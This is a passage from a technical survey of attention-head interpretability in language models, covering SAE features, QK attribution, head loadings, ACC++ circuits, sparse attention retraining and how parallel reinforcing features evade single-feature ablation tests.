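This estimate could be too low, because a job that a head does rarely may not reach the top ten features, or too high, because a reader who misses what ten features have in common will count one general job as several. Kissane and colleagues therefore tested head 10.2 without using the SAE. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes the random characters at the end of web links. On test prompts for either job, ablating 10.2 affected the model's loss more than ablating any other head in its layer. Head 10.2 is also one of the backup name movers in the IOI circuit, so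 its IOI scores describe only one of at least three things it does.

Features can also distinguish heads that share a label. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but the features of 5.1 suggested that it needs a match of at least two tokens, as in "A B C … A B". On random repeated text, 5.1's average attention to the predicted token rose from below 0.3 with one matching token to above 0.7 with longer matches, while 5.5's was already 0.7 with one. Kissane and colleagues then replaced a token in real examples of long matches so that only one token still matched. Average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05 for 5.1, but was still 0.43 for 5.5. This may explain why 5.5 belongs to the IOI circuit and 5.1 does not. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first "John" follows "and" and the second follows a comma, so only one token matches.

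The SAE also clarified a signal inside that circuit. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name, but not how the model represents this position. Three SAE features in layer 5 suggested that the signal records whether the name first appeared before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this hypothesis with ordinary patching, replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with values from other prompts. They scored the result on a scale from 0%, for zero ablation, to 100%, for the normal logit difference. Prompts with new names and extra filler text, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93%. Prompts that only changed "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%, so the signal depends heavily, but not entirely, on that word.

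Heads in larger models have several jobs too. The clearest example in Luger and colleagues' study is the line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also joins the halves of split words and years. They applied PCA, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs, and the three jobs formed separate clusters in each. Their first description of the year job was incomplete. The tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit ending, and the features paired the two parts as expected. But when Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed.

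A head can do several jobs without superposition, because it writes in many dimensions and can put each job's output in separate ones for later components to read. A neuron writes along a single direction, so later components need input from other neurons to distinguish its meanings. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head uses separate dimensions for its jobs.

### One job, several heads

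In attention superposition, several heads together perform a function that none of them shows individually. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it in *Progress on Attention* (2025) with a multi-token transcoder, which predicts a layer's attention output from features that move between positions. Each feature moves according to its own weighted mix of the layer's attention patterns. They also trained a version that tied each feature to a single head. At the same accuracy, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens much more often. In another experiment, an SAE trained on the values of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs, which suggests that some functions are also spread across layers.

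Both comparisons show that a description can be shorter if it combines heads. Neither identifies a function that the heads perform together, and Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still suspected that such functions exist but had no confirmed example from a real language model.

More recent evidence is also indirect. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a model's weight matrices into simple pieces. They train the split so that, for any one input, all but a few pieces can be removed while preserving the output. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the pieces of the attention weights typically span several heads. This shows that a useful description can ignore the boundaries between heads, at least in a small model. Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head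 Gating*, report that language models contain several small sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on the other heads.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit* (2026) avoids some of the uncertainty by training transformers on a task with a known solution. The model has to track several independent hidden factors that generate the training sequences. It represents them in separate, orthogonal parts of the residual stream, but the heads don't have to specialize by factor, because the task constrains only the sum of what they write about each one. If the correct update to a factor is 1, two heads could write 0.5 each, or 1 and 0, or 1.5 and −0.5. The output would be the same in each case, but direct attribution would make the last pair look like one very helpful head and one harmful head. The paper therefore proposes a measure called effective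 subspace attention, which combines attention patterns with OV circuits to recover the heads' total contribution to each factor.

### Writing an attention score as pairs of features

Most of the features discussed so far describe what heads write. Kissane and colleagues leave the QK circuits unexplained, and Jermyn and colleagues found that SAEs trained on attention outputs don't help explain how attention patterns form. Kamath and colleagues introduce QK attribution, which uses features from SAEs trained on the residual stream to explain why a head attends where it does.

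The method replaces the query-side vector $x_i$ and the key-side vector $x_j$ in the attention score with their SAE decompositions. Here $a_f v_f$ are the query-side features, $a'_g v_g$ the key-side features, *b* the constant, and $\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon_j$ the errors. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the score is $x_i^\top M x_j$. Multiplying it out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g a_f a'_g\, v_f^\top M v_g \;+\; \sum_g a'_g\, b^\top M v_g \;+\; \sum_f a_f\, v_f^\top M b \;+\; b^\top M b \;+\; E_{ij}$$

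where $E_{ij} = \varepsilon_i^\top M x_j + (x_i - \varepsilon_i)^\top M \varepsilon_j$ collects every term that contains an error. The sum is exact. A researcher can sort the terms by size and read the largest ones as pairs, such as a "first name" feature on the query side with a "title before a name" feature on the key side.

The role of a term containing the constant *b* depends on whether *b* comes from the query side or the key side. If *b* comes from the query side, the term measures how strongly the head attends to a key feature whatever the current token is. Kamath and colleagues found such a term in the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, where the heads had a general preference for name tokens. If *b* comes from the key side, then apart from differences in normalisation, the term adds the same amount to the score at every position *j* and so cannot change the attention pattern.

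In real models, normalisation comes before the query and key weights, so the method treats it as a fixed linear step and applies it to the feature directions first. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The score then depends on positional information that is not in the residual stream, and *M* has to change with the distance between the two tokens.

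Jermyn and colleagues had earlier tried to learn features for attention patterns directly, by training matched pairs of query and key features and rebuilding the pattern from those pairs alone. In almost every version, around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and they struggled to reproduce the patterns accurately with few active pairs. QK attribution avoids this difficulty because its features come from SAEs trained for another purpose and its error terms keep the sum exact. How much the resulting list explains depends on how much of the score comes from the features rather than the error terms.

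### Finding the heads that carry a link

QK attribution explains one head at one pair of positions, so researchers first need to know which heads matter. Kamath and colleagues start from an attribution graph, which links the features active on a prompt by how much each contributes to later ones. For a link from feature *s* at position *j* to feature *t* at position *i* in the next layer, the loading of head *h* is

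$$\text{loading}_h = A^h_{ij}\; a_s a_t\; v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s$$

The formula resembles direct logit attribution, with a feature direction in place of the direction between two logits. A head has a large loading if it attends from *i* to *j* and its OV circuit maps the source feature to a vector that points along the target feature. The loadings of all heads sum to the part of the link that passes through attention. The rest passes through the MLP or stays in the residual stream.

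This only works if the two features are one layer apart. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, so information may pass between them through many different chains of heads. If four attention layers of 12 heads separate two features, a path can go through any one head in each layer or skip the layer. That gives 13⁴ − 1 = 28,560 chains with at least one head, even without counting intermediate positions. Using features at every layer avoids this problem because each link then crosses only one attention layer and can't involve a chain of heads.

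Kamath and colleagues added the checkpoints by using SAEs on the residual stream. They also considered multi-token transcoders and SAEs on attention outputs, but in both cases reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the attributions. The drawback of residual-stream SAEs is that links through MLPs are no longer linear, so a link may describe only how the model responds near one particular prompt.

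Loadings also have a narrower meaning than ablation effects. They divide up the computation done on one run with attention patterns fixed, so a dormant backup head has no loading.

### Three prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the earlier trace led directly from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" without explaining why the model attended to the first one. Head loadings attributed this link to a small set of heads, and QK attribution showed that these heads favor both names in general and names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the input to those heads' QK circuits. When they steered the features negatively, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

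The OV circuits could still copy "Sally" in this experiment, so the failure must come from where the heads attended. But negative steering also pushes attention away from "Sally" in addition to removing a feature. The result is good evidence that the features can control the attention, but it doesn't measure how much they normally contribute. Self-repair also inflates the number of heads that need steering. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of the other heads, steering fewer than half as many heads produced the same effect.

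For the match to work, "Sally" has to carry the information that "Aunt" came before it. Nearly all the strong links between these two tokens ran through the same few heads. Their attention came mainly from a "first name" feature at "Sally" and a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt". Judged only by a head score or an attention pattern, each would look like a simple previous-token head, but the features suggest that its attention also depends on meaning. Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of the analysis, so their account doesn't explain how the heads would choose between two titles in the same text.

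The model completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (*The opposite of "small" is "*) with "grand" ("big"). An earlier attribution graph linked features for "small" to features for "large" but did not explain the change in meaning. Researchers suspected that some heads turn concepts into their opposites, but could not say what would make those heads active on this prompt. Loadings showed that a limited group of heads carried the link, and that their attention depended on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model's preference for "large" fell sharply and it began to predict synonyms of "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

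The synonyms are more informative than a drop in the right answer alone would be, because they show that the model still used the concept "small" but no longer inverted it, as expected if these heads perform the inversion. The QK features explain when the heads act, but not how an OV circuit, which is a fixed linear map, turns "small" into "large", or whether it does the same for other adjectives.

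The third prompt asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The earlier graph traced the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the list of options but didn't show how the model chose that option. QK attribution showed that the fairly small group of heads connecting the two tend to attend to "correct answer" features on any prompt, because of a term with the query-side constant, and do so more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, sometimes while also boosting them on option A or C, and report that the experiments supported this mechanism.

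Features explained how the model selects an answer it has marked as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features on the question. But Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because the inputs from other tokens passed through error terms.

### Competition between positions

Each of these explanations concerns a score before the softmax, while attention depends on how that score compares with the scores of other positions. Suppose that a text mentions both Aunt Sally and someone called John, and that a head gives them these scores:

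| Feature pair | "Sally" | "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Any name | 4 | 4 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |

If we ignore all other tokens, "Sally" gets 73% of the attention and "John" gets 27%. The "any name" pair comes first in the list for "Sally", but removing it from both positions would leave this split unchanged. It would matter if the comparison included words that aren't names.

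QK attribution can be calculated at every position, including terms that lower a score, so it provides the information needed for this comparison. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important comparisons, so they have to look for them by hand. Luger and colleagues studied one pair of positions at a time and note that they would miss any rule based on competition. For example, a head could attend to one kind of token when it is present, and otherwise to another, by giving the first kind higher scores.

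### From one prompt to a general description

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying heads on a wide range of text. It combines attention patterns, summary statistics and feature attributions for the QK and OV circuits. When they used it on the head that selects multiple-choice answers, none of the examples that activated the head most strongly were multiple-choice questions.

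In all the examples, the head copied content the model had already marked as relevant. The features that marked this content differed between dialogue and sentiment classification. These features point in nearly orthogonal directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head performs one general function. They base this on a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test on new text.

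HeadVis also shows that a standard score for induction heads can miss related behaviour. The score measures how much a head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, so it doesn't capture the rhyme-matching head, which does the same thing with sounds. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match antonyms, kinship terms, words across languages, or the first items of two lists. The QK features distinguish these heads from ordinary induction heads and from each other.

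Another head attends to places that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, including one foreign city. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head's weights explain this. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its cities were slightly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17, but the head's query and key weights changed it to −0.47.

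On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. In one example, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" gave 0.87 of its attention to an unrelated word, "a". QK attribution revealed a feature for Zambia at "a", a connection not visible from the words alone. An earlier head had written the feature there after attending to the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" cut the attention to 0.08, as expected if the head responds to a mismatch between countries. But with the other 51 African countries the median was only 0.27, so a mismatch can explain only part of the original 0.87.

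### Signals without a trained dictionary

A trained dictionary can miss information or split it into unhelpful pieces. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) avoids this by taking directions from the head's own weights. Its method, attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for the fewest directions and earlier components without which a head would not have attended to a given token.

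The directions come from the singular value decomposition of the head's query-key matrix, which turns the attention score into a sum of matched query and key directions:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k (x_i^\top u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k^\top x_j)$$

Here $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the query and key directions of channel *k*, and $\sigma_k$ is its strength, including the usual scaling constant. Because $x_i$ and $x_j$ are sums of everything that earlier components wrote, each component contributes a share of every channel. ACC needs one ordinary run of the model and no contrast prompts.

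To account for competition between positions, ACC replaces the softmax with a linear measure called relative attention, which is the score of a token minus the average score of the others:

$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1} \sum_{k \neq j} s_{ik}$$

A token that gets more than an equal share of the attention must have positive relative attention, but the reverse doesn't hold. With scores of 5, 10, 0 and 0, the first token has a relative attention of 1.67 but receives only 0.7% of the attention. A component can therefore raise relative attention without much changing where the head attends.

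Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, correct this in ACC++. They treat every combination of an earlier component and a channel as a candidate signal. Integrated gradients estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight after the softmax. The method then removes candidates in order of importance, recalculating the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that supplied the signals builds a circuit for a single prompt. The IOI circuits were much smaller than those from ACC:

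| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Links, ACC | Links, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Removing the signals in the smaller circuits still stops the head from attending. But the search ends as soon as attention falls below a threshold set by a rule of thumb, so it can leave out other signals that also contributed. ACC++ also cannot trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, which limits its use on tasks that depend heavily on MLPs.

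ACC++ finds signals without labels, and Franco and colleagues label them afterwards. A language model reads the contexts where a signal is strongest and proposes a short description, and a judge model checks whether the description fits those contexts better than random ones. On IOI prompts, 63% of signals passed this test in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. To pass, a description only has to do better than chance. The descriptions' median accuracy was 0.60 to 0.70, depending on the model, compared with a published 0.76 for SAE features.

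Some directions may also have no simple label. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), a forerunner of ACC, argues that a head can respond to more concepts than it has channels if each concept uses a combination of a few channels. A single channel would then help represent several concepts. Most ACC++ signals use only one channel, which keeps them simple, but that channel may still have several meanings.

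The signals revealed a difference that was not visible in the head scores. Name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small is important whichever name comes first, but it receives very different signals in the two cases. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes the same signal at "to". The match directs 9.9's attention to "Kelly". When the indirect object comes first, it can't be the second item, and 9.9 relies on more general signals about repeated structure. In Pythia-160M, circuits varied more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names.

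The labels come from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. But Kissane and colleagues' experiments support this label, since they used a different method and also found that the order of the names around "and" matters. Averaging the IOI score over both name orders would combine two different ways of directing the same head.

### Retraining a model to attend less

Changing the model can also make attention easier to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training existing models with a gate on every connection between two tokens. Each gate is open with probability $\text{sigmoid}(q_i^\top k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss close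 to that of the original model.

After retraining, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections on average, and OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, used 0.44%. Loss rose slightly in both, from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo. On a task of copying a string of letters, nine heads were enough to explain 90% of the retrained GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across all the tasks, circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

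Draye and colleagues then measured which heads carry the links between transcoder features. They calculated the total strength of a link, removed every path through one head, and took the difference as that head's contribution. This works for links across many layers without checkpoints, though a path through two heads counts towards both. To account for 90% of a link, the sparse GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than the original. Because closed gates contribute nothing, the calculation for each graph took minutes instead of hours.

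On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the links from "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. Draye and colleagues say that this agrees with the antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both circuits depend on recognising a request for an opposite, but "opposite" features affected the query side in Claude 3.5 Haiku, while in the sparse GPT-2 they acted mainly on the key side and features for bracketed tokens shaped the queries.

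The simpler circuits describe the retrained model, and matching the original's loss doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism. The penalty on open gates encourages removing a connection whenever another can serve the same function. If the original model reached "small" by several routes, retraining could have removed some of them, so finding a single route afterwards wouldn't show that the original had only one.

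## Whether parallel reinforcing features go undetected

Researchers often argue from a head score and a feature to a mechanism in three steps, and none of the steps rules out a second feature that does the same work. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes by copying "Sally" from earlier in the text, the argument would go like this:

1. A small set of heads matters, because these heads carry "Sally" from its first mention to the end of the prompt.
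2. A feature for the name of an aunt or uncle explains their attention, because it raises the attention score of "Sally".
3. Suppressing that feature changes the answer.
4. Therefore, the aunt-or-uncle feature is the mechanism that directs these heads to "Sally".

Kamath and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, because they found that the same heads also favour names in general. The first three statements show only that the aunt-or-uncle feature contributes. The fourth also requires the premise that no other feature has the same effect.

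Removing the first feature may not reveal a second feature that also draws attention to "Sally". Even with the second feature present, the heads would sometimes keep attending there and sometimes stop, depending on the softmax.

### Two softmax calculations

Suppose that a head chooses between a target position and one rival, and that two feature pairs each add the same amount to the target's score. The target's attention is then

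$$A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{target}} - s_{\text{rival}})}}$$

These are the results for two sets of scores:

| Scores | Both pairs present | One pair removed | Both pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair adds 3, rival scores 0 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.5 |
| Each pair adds 2, rival scores 3 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.047 |

When the rival scores 0, removing either pair lowers attention by only 0.045. Removing both lowers it by 0.498, more than five times the sum of the separate effects. An analyst who removed one pair at a time would conclude that neither matters much, even though nothing else draws attention to the target. The two contributions add up, but the softmax is nearly saturated, so the result resembles an OR gate.

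When the rival scores 3, removing either pair sends most of the attention to the rival. The two pairs contribute equally, but an analyst who tested only one would see a clear success and have no reason to look for the other. The size of the effect would not reveal the second pair either. Removing either pair lowers the attention by 0.462 from the original 0.731, so each pair on its own seems to explain 63% of the attention.

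Measuring the log-odds, $\log(A/(1-A))$, avoids both problems because the log-odds equal the target's score minus the rival's. They fall from 6 to 3 to 0 in the first row and from 1 to −1 to −3 in the second, so each pair has the same effect whether or not the other is present. With more than two positions, one can use the logarithm of the ratio between two attention weights. QK attribution lists the contributions to these scores directly, so an analyst who reads the whole list can find both pairs before intervening.

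Strong interventions can also make one feature look solely responsible. In the first row, reversing the sign of one pair changes its contribution from 3 to −3, so the target's total score becomes 0 and its attention 0.5, as if both pairs were gone. Kamath and colleagues used negative steering on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. Ameisen and colleagues reverse the sign of features in their standard experiments and report that setting features to zero often doesn't change a prediction meaningfully. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. Parallel features that the intervention leaves in place are one possible reason.

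### Parallel features inside one attention score

The "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt shows that real attention scores can have this structure. Its "Mary" pair and its aunt-or-uncle pair both increase attention to "Sue", and the cross terms, such as the one between "Mary" on the query side and the aunt-or-uncle feature on the key side, are weak.

The weak cross terms show that these are two separate matches. If each match adds 3 and the cross terms add nothing, the total is 6. A head could reach the same total with a single broad match, in which all four combinations of query and key features add 1.5. One direction on each side would describe that whole interaction, while separate matches need at least two, which is why Kamath and colleagues say that the table of interactions has a rank of at least 2. An experimenter could check by removing "Mary" from the query side and the aunt-or-uncle feature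 from the key side. The score would fall to 0 if the matches were separate, but only to 1.5 if there were one broad match.

This is good evidence that one feature pair can be a correct but incomplete explanation of attention. Kamath and colleagues call even the two-pair account a "dramatic oversimplification", because several other kinds of interaction also contributed. However, the evidence for this prompt comes from attributions rather than interventions, so it doesn't show whether either pair alone would be enough for the model to answer "Sue".

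One feature can also act through two groups of heads. When Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, they found "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance heads", which do so when the two don't match. They weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of both groups. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

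A researcher who knew about only one of these groups could make the same change to the features throughout the model, see the answer flip, and attribute the flip to the wrong heads. In further experiments, the scaled output of a single head from either group could flip the answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, so they are probably not specific to bananas.

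### Routes that add up at the output

Parallel routes can also stay separate until the final logits. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four kinds of component that raise the right answer:

- Subject heads read the subject and write facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
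- Relation heads read the words that say what kind of fact to give, and raise many possible answers, such as "Italy" and "Spain".
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the last token raise many answers of the right kind.

To separate these roles, Chughtai and colleagues divided each head's direct logit attribution among groups of source tokens:

$$\text{DLA}(h, G) = \sum_{j \in G} A_{\text{END},j}\, (W_O W_V x_j) \cdot d$$

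where *G* is the subject or the relation, and *d* is now the direction of the right answer's logit relative to the average over the whole vocabulary. They called a head a subject head if the subject tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation tokens on average, and a relation head if the reverse was true.

Subject heads can write facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the question. For example, when a prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, a subject head still writes "basketball". Relation heads raise about the same answers whatever the subject is. Usually, neither group solves the task alone, but the right answer is the one that both raise.

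Two common measurements would hide the relation heads. The first compares the right answer with one wrong answer of the same kind. A head that raises "basketball" and "tennis" equally adds nothing to the difference between them. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the IOI circuit, where comparing "Mary" with "John" isolates how the model chooses between names but not why it predicts a name at all. The second judges the heads by patching alone. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the top few relation heads, performance did not fall on average, which they took as evidence that these heads don't depend on the subject.

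They call a computation additive if several components each raise the right answer, their effects on other answers differ, and their contributions reinforce each other on the right one. The requirement for different effects excludes two identical copies of a component, which would still count as parallel under the definition used here. Their example is a model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. For 12 the total is 0.5, so the model answers "true". Removing either circuit lowers the total to −0.5, which makes the answer wrong. As in the second softmax calculation, knocking out one circuit changes the answer but doesn't reveal that the other contributes just as much.

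Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. They found similar mechanisms in brief checks of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the division may be less clear in those models.

Ameisen and colleagues found a similar structure with features instead of heads. Their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another leads from "Michael Jordan" to basketball. Suppressing the starting features of either path had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller effect on the starting features of the other path. This smaller effect supports the view that the paths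 are separate, because if "Michael Jordan" had worked by activating the "sport" features, suppressing it would have weakened them too.

The wrong answer a model gives after an intervention can also show that a parallel mechanism still works. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with one set of features for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the last-digit features failed but the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. An experimenter who recorded only that the answer was wrong would have missed that the size features still worked. Ameisen and colleagues argue that necessity can be too restrictive a test of whether a mechanism matters, because mechanisms often work in parallel like this.

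Parallel routes also occur beyond short prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a finding that, while a model reasons step by step, several pathways write the answer at the same time, each taking it from a different part of the text, such as the question, the worked examples or the model's own reasoning.

### Hundreds of thousands of weak features

The previous examples involve few enough routes for a person to list. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a behaviour that depends on a very large number of routes. They added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B at layer 37 of 62 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model reported an injected thought in about 39% of these trials and never did so without an injection.

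Transcoder features suggested a two-stage process. "Gate" features in later layers promote the answer "No" and are most active without an injection. "Evidence carriers" in earlier layers become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Some carriers are specific to a concept, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others, which are features for interjections and informal transitions, respond to many concepts.

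| Experiment | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate fewer than 200 gates | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Ablate 441,000 evidence carriers | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Patch gates into runs without an injection | 0% | 25.1% at most |
| Patch all carriers into runs without an injection | 0% | about 10.5% |
| Ablate the layer 45 MLP | 39.0% | 24.2% |

Ablating only the top-ranked carriers had a modest effect. If we divide the total drop equally among all 441,000 carriers, each accounts for about 0.00006 percentage points. The carriers are therefore parallel features that no realistic single-feature test could detect, although their paths converge at the gates. Macar and colleagues confirmed this part of the process on three gates. Ablating the carriers roughly doubled the activation of the top-ranked gate and made the other two more active.

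The patching results show that the carriers are only part of the mechanism. Setting every carrier to its value from a run with an injection produced only about a quarter of the usual detection rate. The injected vector itself may also matter, because later layers can read it directly from the residual stream.

Macar and colleagues used direct logit attribution to find the gates, choosing them from the 200 features that most strongly promoted "No". Ablating the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no measurable effect, so a large attribution score does not guarantee a large effect. Detection depends more on removing the support for "No" than on the features that promote "Yes".

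Macar and colleagues' evidence about attention is harder to interpret. They took the 50 heads with the largest gradient attribution and trained simple classifiers to predict, from the residual stream, whether the model would detect a concept. Adding a head's output changed accuracy by an average of −0.1 ± 0.3 percentage points. Ablating whole attention layers also had little effect. They say these results are consistent with either redundant circuits or a mechanism that runs mainly through MLPs.

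The classifiers can't distinguish these two explanations, because a head that repeats information already in the residual stream would not improve a classifier's accuracy. A separate attribution analysis found that attention in layers 39 and 61 helped pass on the signal for several concepts. Macar and colleagues therefore describe the role of attention as unclear.

### Where a parallel feature can hide

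Even a researcher who looks for parallel features may not see them, because each stage of the analysis leaves something out.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, even with an average of 235 active features per token. This average doesn't show how much of a particular behaviour the features explain, because the missing part may be decisive on some prompts, such as the request for password-stealing software, and irrelevant on others. An experimenter can test for a hidden route by keeping the features at their normal values and replacing only the error with its value from a contrast prompt. If the answer changes, the error carries information that the features do not.

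Ameisen and colleagues prune the least influential nodes from their graphs to make them readable. For one prompt about an acronym, their default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes with a score of 0.87. This score measures how much of the influence in the graph comes from the remaining features and tokens rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

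Pruning is most likely to hide a route made of many weak features. Suppose one feature has 60% of the influence and 40 others have 1% each. A cut-off at 80% of total influence keeps the large feature and only 20 of the small ones, although the 40 small ones together have two-thirds as much influence as the large one. Restoring the pruned nodes and ablating them as a group would test for such a route, since ablating them one at a time would probably show no effect.

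A dictionary can divide one concept among several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Suppressing one "say during" feature could therefore leave others active. In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, so the general feature might represent US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Grouping features with similar effects and suppressing them together helps with both problems. Repeating the analysis with a dictionary of a different size shows whether the features depend on dictionary size.

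A cross-layer transcoder can also hide reinforcement between features. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer showed "Copenhagen" features activating a "Denmark" feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other through later layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged these repeated steps, so the reinforcement disappeared from its graph. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model also reinforces the features across layers, the simpler graph is unfaithful to it. Comparing the two types of transcoder is one way to look for this loss.

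Attribution graphs usually show only active features, but a route can work by keeping a feature inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress "can't answer" features, so the "can't answer" features don't appear in the graph for a question about Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing Michael Jordan with an invented name, Michael Batkin, and including features that were active on either prompt. The gates in Gemma3-27B would also be easy to miss, because a successful injection suppresses them.

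Head loadings are available only for links in the graph, so a head that carries a missing link gets no loading. Other heads can also compensate during an intervention. Researchers can add heads to the tested group until the effect stops growing, running the experiment once with the remaining heads' attention patterns frozen and once with them free. If they already have a list of important heads, they can follow Gong and colleagues and measure which other heads matter more once the listed heads are removed. This can find both dormant backup heads and heads that were already contributing.

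A ranking of attention heads can't include MLPs, such as those that raise sports names in Pythia-2.8b or the one in layer 45 of Gemma3-27B. The direct test is to ablate the heads, the MLPs and then both, and calculate the cross-interaction between the two groups. A positive value would suggest that each group can partly stand in for the other. It also matters whether attention can change during the experiment. Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention patterns when they suppress a feature, so their experiments can't detect any effect the feature has on where heads attend.

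### Removing everything named

There is also a test that doesn't require knowing where to look. An experimenter removes every feature named in the explanation at once and measures how much of the behaviour is left:

$$\text{leftover} = \frac{L(\text{named features removed}) - L(x')}{L(x) - L(x')}$$

Here *L* is the logit difference or another measure of the behaviour, *x* is the clean prompt and *x'* is the contrast prompt. A leftover of 0 means the behaviour has fallen to the contrast level, and 1 means the removal made no difference. For a single attention score, the experimenter can subtract the named terms and recompute the softmax, because the QK attribution sum is exact. In the first softmax calculation, removing a named pair should reduce attention to 0.5 if nothing else contributes, but attention stays at 0.953, which is clear evidence of a second contribution.

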